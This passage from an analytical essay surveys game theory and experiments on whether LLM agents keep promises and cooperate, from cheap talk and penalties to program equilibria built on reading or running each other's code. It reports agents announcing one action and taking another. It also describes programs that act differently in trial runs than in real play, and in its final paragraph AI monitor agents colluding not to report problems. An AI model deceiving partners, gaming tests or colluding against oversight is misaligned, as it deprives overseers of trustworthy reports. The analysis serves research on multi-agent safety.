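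One of the games shows why the rate of broken promises is not very informative by itself. Five diners split a bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which that diner pays 1.20. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 percent of their announcements and earned 2 each, because they ordered the expensive dish. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4 percent but earned 2.99 each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

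In mixed groups, agents also differed in how they treated announcements. Llama tended to act as if the others would keep their word, and the others did not. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while they earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both honestly announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose, but they still earned only 2.

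*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked whether agents in a simulated economy kept their email promises to send money or goods in time. The agents kept 31.5 percent of the 467 promises in emails that the study classed as neutral, and 56.9 percent of the 58 in emails it classed as misaligned. The tone of a message therefore did not reliably indicate whether its sender would deliver.

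An agent may also break a promise without intending to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent can't keep because of how its owner has deployed it, as when an agent with no memory between conversations promises to check back tomorrow. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and those that reason at length, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone with no right to release them from it. In an exchange from *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude described an action as cooperation when the payoffs made it defection. A promise worded this way can be sincere and still mislead a listener who has read the payoffs correctly.

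### What talking adds to joint play

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, compared groups of agents that could talk before acting with groups that could not. In a four-player stag hunt, groups of four different models never cooperated without talking, but their cooperation rate rose to 96.7 percent when each agent could send a single word beforehand. In groups of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. The agents in this game had a common interest and needed only enough confidence in each other to act on it.

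They also tested a ten-round game in which four agents could put tokens into a common pool. The pool grew by a fixed factor, and the agents shared it equally. After each round they could pay to punish one another.

| Growth of the pool | Could agents talk? | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 times | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 times | No | 55% | 457.9 |
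| 4 times | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the lower rate, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token and loses 0.6. Talk increased contributions but reduced payoffs by almost a third. The larger contributions alone would have raised the group's earnings, so the loss must have come from punishment. At the higher rate, where a contributor gets the whole token back and everyone else gains one too, talk produced full cooperation.

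Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds, either without messages or with each agent sending one sentence before every round. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift and harmony. In snowdrift, a player does best by cooperating when the other defects, and in harmony, cooperating is always better.

| Game | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
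|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Snowdrift | 61.6% | 84.4% |
| Stag hunt | 70.6% | 89.1% |
| Harmony | 70.5% | 89.9% |

The rise in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't contradict the theory of one-shot promises, because these players met repeatedly and could respond to earlier moves. But the rise was almost as large in the harmony game, where no agent needed a promise to see that cooperating was better. Without messages, two of the four models mostly alternated between their actions from round to round in every game, and messages largely stopped this.

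When Lorè and colleagues replayed the decisions of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, its partner's message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points, but even irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4. Presenting the same irrelevant sentences as the partner's message increased switching instead, so content and source also mattered. Higher cooperation after a conversation therefore does not by itself show that agents exchanged credible information. Comparing the results with those from irrelevant messages can separate some of these effects.

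### Statements that a listener can use

A listener can use a statement without inspecting the speaker if the listener can check the statement's consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the courier had a depot record of how long a job took, which it could show the shop or hide but could not forge. The courier wants the shop to believe that jobs take a long time, so it would show the record whenever a job was very long. The shop would then take a missing record to mean a shorter job, which would give the courier a reason to show records of moderately long jobs too. The same reasoning would apply to shorter and shorter jobs, until the courier hid only the records of the shortest ones. The shop has to know whether the courier wants jobs to seem longer or shorter than they were,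 but not by how much.

An explanation can be checked when a prediction follows from it. If the courier's agent says it refused an afternoon slot because of the $12 limit, the shop can ask for a quote with a limit of $14. If the agent still refuses, the limit was probably not the reason, or not the only one. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so the shop may need to ask several times, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they sampled 30 responses to each prompt. The shop also has to ask for quotes rather than bookings, because a test booking may send out a real van.

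A record of past statements helps even when the speaker is unreliable. An observer who had noticed that Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one could have predicted their orders almost perfectly. The listener needs a stable relation between words and actions, and honesty is only one such relation. The record has to be long enough, because a courier that kept 18 of its last 20 promises could plausibly have a true rate of keeping promises anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. The record also loses value if the owner changes the model, registers under a new name, or keeps small promises so that it can break a large one.

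Agents can also keep a record of their own promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* found that models followed the right rule more reliably when they had both a ledger of what they had promised to whom and the rule that only the person owed a promise may cancel it.

A penalty can make lying unprofitable when checks are rare. If a false statement gains the speaker *g*, and someone detects it with probability *p*, the penalty *F* must satisfy:

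pF > g

Suppose the courier saves $4 by falsely claiming that it has assigned a van, and a marketplace catches one such claim in four. The penalty must then exceed $16 to deter the lie. Refunding the $12 price would not be enough, so the marketplace might demand a deposit. The marketplace must estimate what the courier gains from lying, but it does not need access to the courier's agent.

The penalty also applies when an agent sincerely promises a van and is wrong. This gives the courier a reason to test the agent on past jobs and limit what it may promise, though it can't make the agent's self-knowledge more accurate. The courier can do this testing much more easily than the shop because it has the records and can run its own agent as often as it likes.

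## Cooperating when each side gains by defecting

A penalty can make an agent keep its word only if someone can collect it. Without such a penalty, two agents may face the prisoner's dilemma, in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. If they meet only once and can't see each other's code, neither agent's choice can influence the other's, so each earns more by defecting.

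In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models to maximise their own points in four games of this general kind. The five more recent models defected almost every time, with or without extended reasoning, but the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

### Repeated play

Suppose that after every round there is another with probability δ. Both agents cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that considers defecting now compares these expected totals:

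Keep cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ is at least 1/2. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting brings no net gain if the agent expects at least one later round on average. The threat is credible because once both agents expect defection, defecting is each one's best reply.

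Grim trigger requires:

- Visible actions. Each agent has to find out whether the other defected.
- A recognisable identity. A defector must not be able to come back as a stranger.
- A future without a known end. If both agents know which round is the last, they defect in it because no punishment can follow. Their behaviour in the round before then has no effect on the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

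Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation through the threat of retaliation, without either agent having access to the other's code or internal state. But each agent has to expect the other to punish defection, and uninterrupted cooperation provides no evidence that the other would, because an agent that would never retaliate behaves the same way until somebody defects. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however likely the next round is, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

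### Errors and new names

Suppose a marketplace publishes what each agent did, but lists a cooperator as a defector with probability *e*. Both agents see the same record. If they both cooperate, the record is correct for both with probability q = (1 − e)², and otherwise the punishment starts by mistake. Repeating the calculation with this risk gives the condition:

δq ≥ 1/2

If errors occur 5 percent of the time, *q* is about 0.90 and δ must be at least 0.55, so the incentive to cooperate is only slightly weaker, but the payoffs fall much more. If δ is 0.99, the agents can expect 100 rounds, but a false record ends their cooperation after about ten. Each earns 119 on average, compared with 300 without errors.

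The agents would waste less with a milder punishment, such as defecting for two rounds after a recorded defection and then cooperating again. With errors at 5 percent and δ at 0.99, each would earn about 268. But the agents need a longer future for this to work. Without errors, two rounds of punishment deter a defector only if δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.62.

Errors are harder to handle without a shared record, because the agents may disagree about whether anyone has defected. Under tit-for-tat, for example, each agent copies the other's previous move. If one mistakes a single cooperative move for a defection, the two take turns defecting until another error occurs, and each averages a payoff of 2.5 per round.

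New names are a more serious problem when they cost nothing. If strangers start by cooperating with one another, an agent can defect against each partner and return under a new name, earning 5 in every round. To prevent this, a marketplace could charge a fee *F* for each name. Let *V* be what an agent in good standing expects to earn from the next round onwards. Defecting once and buying a new name doesn't pay if:

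5 + δ(V − F) ≤ 3 + δV, and so F ≥ 2/δ

When δ is 0.8, the fee must be at least 2.5, and honest newcomers must pay it too. Agents could instead defect against every new name for two rounds, but this also penalizes honest newcomers for what others might do.

In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models that changed partners every round and saw their new partner's history cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent treated this way would have a reason to discard even a good record. However, the agents without a history were those in their first round, so some of the difference may come from how models play the first round.

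### Matching source code

Agents that meet only once can still make their choices depend on each other if each program receives the other's source code before acting. Their owners then choose programs instead of moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz achieved cooperation with a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies earn 3 each. An owner who submits any other program against it faces a defector and earns at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and notes that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had presented similar programs before Tennenholtz.

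CliqueBot only compares two files, so it doesn't have to analyze what the other program does. But one extra space or a renamed variable makes two CliqueBots defect against each other. Programmers who have never communicated will almost certainly write different text, even if their programs always behave alike.

A program's author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know about them in advance. Two programs can't contain each other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other. Code matching therefore works like a convention in which everyone submits the same published file, and black-box components have no such agreement.

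### Proving that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues used proofs about the opponent's behaviour instead of comparing text. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, B the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and □P the statement that a proof of P exists. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, goes like this:

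1. By construction, □A implies B and □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies A and B.
3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if the system can prove "□P implies P", it can also prove P.
4. The system can prove step 2, so it can prove A and B. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

The proof doesn't depend on the wording of the programs, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

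Mutual defection would have been just as consistent with the two programs' rules, but they cooperate because they look for proofs of cooperation. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument with the two actions exchanged shows that two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) present such surprises as a sign that game theorists still understand these games poorly, even when each side can read everything about the other.

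FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, and an unconditional cooperator fails it. PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second proof because it must show that the opponent's own search for a proof will fail.

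A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. The paper's program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent cooperates. The search always ends because there are only finitely many texts up to that length, and two copies of DupocBot cooperate if *k* is large enough.

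A program that searches through possible proofs may finish far too late to be useful, because 50 symbols can form about 10^170 texts of just 100 characters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore determined what such programs do without running them. Language models wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Among other results, they proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, which answered a question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

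Some cases remain undecided. An opponent may cooperate only because its own search for a proof has failed, and a proof of that failure may be too long for DupocBot to find within its search limit. DupocBot would then defect against a program that was going to cooperate.

### Running the other program

A program can run its opponent's code instead of proving what the opponent will do. The simplest such program runs the opponent with its own code as the input, then copies the opponent's move. But if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever acts.

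Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's action. When two copies of the program meet, this creates a chain of simulations. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the average length is 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that action, so both programs always cooperate.

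A constant defector still meets unconditional cooperation with probability ε, and earns:

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is less than the 3 it could have earned by submitting a copy of Oesterheld's program, as long as ε is below 1/2.

An opponent that defects only sometimes is harder to deter. Suppose it cooperates with probability *p*, with a fresh random draw each time it runs. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent earns on average:

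1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

If ε is 0.4 and *p* is 0.9, the expression equals 3.014, slightly more than 3. It is highest at *p* = 1 only if ε is at most 1/3, so with these payoffs the designer should keep ε below 1/3.

Oesterheld's program has to run its opponent but doesn't have to analyse it, so the opponent can remain mostly a black box. It could be a table, a neural network or an encrypted file, as long as it runs and returns an action. However, it must behave the same way in a trial run as in the actual game. A remote server whose owner recognises trial calls could cooperate in all of them and then defect in the actual game.

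Oesterheld's program and FairBot can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) covers such pairings of different kinds of program. If FairBot could prove that Oesterheld's program always cooperates with it, FairBot would cooperate. Oesterheld's program would then cooperate too, either unconditionally or by copying FairBot's move. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

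With three players, each run may have to start two others, so the number of runs can keep growing if ε is below 1/2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses more general programs of this type. If all the programs use the same random sequence to decide when to stop, every branch can end at the same depth.

### Partial access

An agent may have some evidence about the other's program without having full access to its code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that such evidence is useless if each owner could replace its program with one that acts differently in the actual game but looks the same to the opponent. The opponent then can't reward or punish the change, and the only equilibria without randomisation lead to the same outcomes as if the code were hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They give the example of testing a black box on a set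 of inputs, which deters cheating only if the program can't tell those inputs from real ones.

Access to another agent's program may also be expensive. Suppose a shop pays a courier in advance. If the courier delivers, the shop gains 2 and the courier gains 1. If the courier keeps the money without delivering, the shop loses 4 and the courier gains 3. If they deal only once and the shop can't see the courier's code, the courier would keep the money, so the shop doesn't order. Now suppose the shop can pay 0.2 to run the courier's program before ordering and find out what it will do.

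The shop won't pay to check the courier every time, because a courier that always expected a check would always deliver, making the check a waste. In one equilibrium, the shop checks two thirds of the time and the courier cheats 5 percent of the time. The shop earns 1.7 on average and the courier 1, so both do better than with no order. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) also gives examples in which cheap simulation helps only the player who simulates, or makes both worse off.

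Measuring how similar two agents are reveals less about them than a trial run does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes policies under which an agent cooperates if the measured difference between the two players is below a threshold. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning that could lead an agent to favor such a policy. Suppose two agents plan to cooperate, and one believes that if it switches to defection, the other will switch too with probability *b*. It then expects to earn 5 − 4*b* by switching and 3 by cooperating, so it prefers to cooperate if *b* is above 1/2.

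Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Evidential decision theory allows this, but under causal decision theory the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other agent's. A program that copies its opponent avoids the dispute, because changing the opponent's program causes the copying program to copy something different.

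In a single-round game, Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent. Six always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching fully somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at 80 percent similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

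Whether the models cooperated depended little on where the score came from. Only two of the five, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, largely disregarded a score based on random coin tosses or die rolls, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time when that score was 100 percent. When Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores, the results depended on the questions they used. In their version of the dilemma, each player receives 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Models averaged 1.73 when the score measured agreement on moral questions, but only 1.02 when it measured agreement on very hard academic questions. A high score is a reason to cooperate only if it predicts the opponent's choice in the dilemma itself.

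### A third party that enforces the deal

Two agents can cooperate without inspecting each other if both can inspect a third program and trust it to act for them. Suppose each agent may delegate its move to a public mediator, which cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other does not delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, whatever the other does.

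A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other defects, cooperating earns 2.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Somebody has to observe the moves and collect the payment, and both agents must value it on the same scale as their other payoffs.

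Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements in their four games. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defected and 1 that everyone cooperated:

| Arrangement | Average score with all models equally common | Score after higher-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
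| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8, well above the threshold, which is also 1/2 for their prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and records that include earlier partners can all support full cooperation in a strong form of equilibrium. For records of each partner alone, they showed only the weaker result that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The averages are lower mainly because models made mistakes under some of these arrangements. Competition helped under these arrangements because cooperative play earned more, but without any such arrangement, competition eliminated the remaining cooperators.

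### Experiments with visible strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can work out a program's strategy from its code. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 percent of the time, and still 84 percent when the researchers replaced all names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that used random numbers were harder to predict. The test is fairly easy, since a program that cooperates with a constant cooperator may still exploit other opponents.

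In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Each pair of programs played ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then the agents saw their opponent's code and wrote new programs. This cycle ran ten times. Some agents had instructions to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could become stable.

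Reading code may have contributed little to the cooperation. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and much less afterwards, as agents turned to simple rules such as tit-for-tat. Agents can use those rules when they play ten rounds and see each other's moves, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would do in a single round with only code to go on.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used strategies written in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player decides whether to share a sum equally or take all of it, after Claude Opus 4.6 has read both strategies and worked out what the decider's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against all nine, including a copy of itself. The winner, Mirror, shares with anyone who would share with it:

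| Strategy | Shared with | Received a share from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The strategy that always shared lost income because some other strategies refused to share with anyone who rewarded takers. When two Mirrors met, sharing and taking were both consistent with their rule, so the language model had to choose. One model interpreted every strategy, so the players never disagreed about what a text meant, whereas agents from different developers might well disagree.

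Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency from 0, where a program received no information about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it knew exactly which program it faced. They used eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. In one series, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a program they would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The jump was probably this sharp partly because the set of programs was small and the 80 percent rule was fixed. When programs required only 50 percent, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and when they required certainty, only full transparency was enough.

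### What visible code cannot settle

No general method can determine from a program's code what it will do. If a checker could always tell whether a program will cooperate, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about it. In practice, predicting behavior from code is difficult well before this theoretical limit applies. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

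A program doesn't have to analyse every opponent successfully, so this objection is weaker than it seems. If FairBot finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, it defects and earns at least 1, so it may miss some chances to cooperate but is never exploited. Programmers who want others to cooperate with their programs also have a reason to make them easy to analyse, since a short program with a clear rule can be a better partner than a sophisticated one that nobody can predict.

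Neural networks make cooperation harder, because reading a network's weights doesn't reveal when it will defect. An opponent can test the network by running it, which requires no explanation, but the network's answers may change with small differences in the input, and it may behave differently if it can recognise a test. A language model could instead write a short program to play for it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. The opponent then only has to analyse that program, provided the model can't overrule it later.

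Programs that cooperate by reading each other's source code also need a guarantee that the code they read is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial parts of their set-up. The owner of a remote server could publish FairBot's code but run a program that always defects. A host that both owners trust could run the two programs and carry out their moves, but the owners would then depend on the host much as they would on a mediator.

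Even reliable transparency can hurt the agent that provides it. An unconditional cooperator that reveals its code earns 0 against any opponent that exploits it, including PrudentBot. A purchasing agent's code may reveal the highest price it would pay, and the seller can then demand that price. In one example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, two players cooperate as long as one doesn't try to guess the other's password. Both would prefer simulation to be impractical, because it could reveal the password and end their cooperation.

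Cooperation between two agents can also harm everyone else. Two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma when each could gain by undercutting the other, and their customers benefit if both "defect". Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents meant to check one another's work, since agents that can predict each other may agree not to report problems. Whoever sets up such a system may want to limit what the agents can learn about each other while giving a human auditor full access to both.
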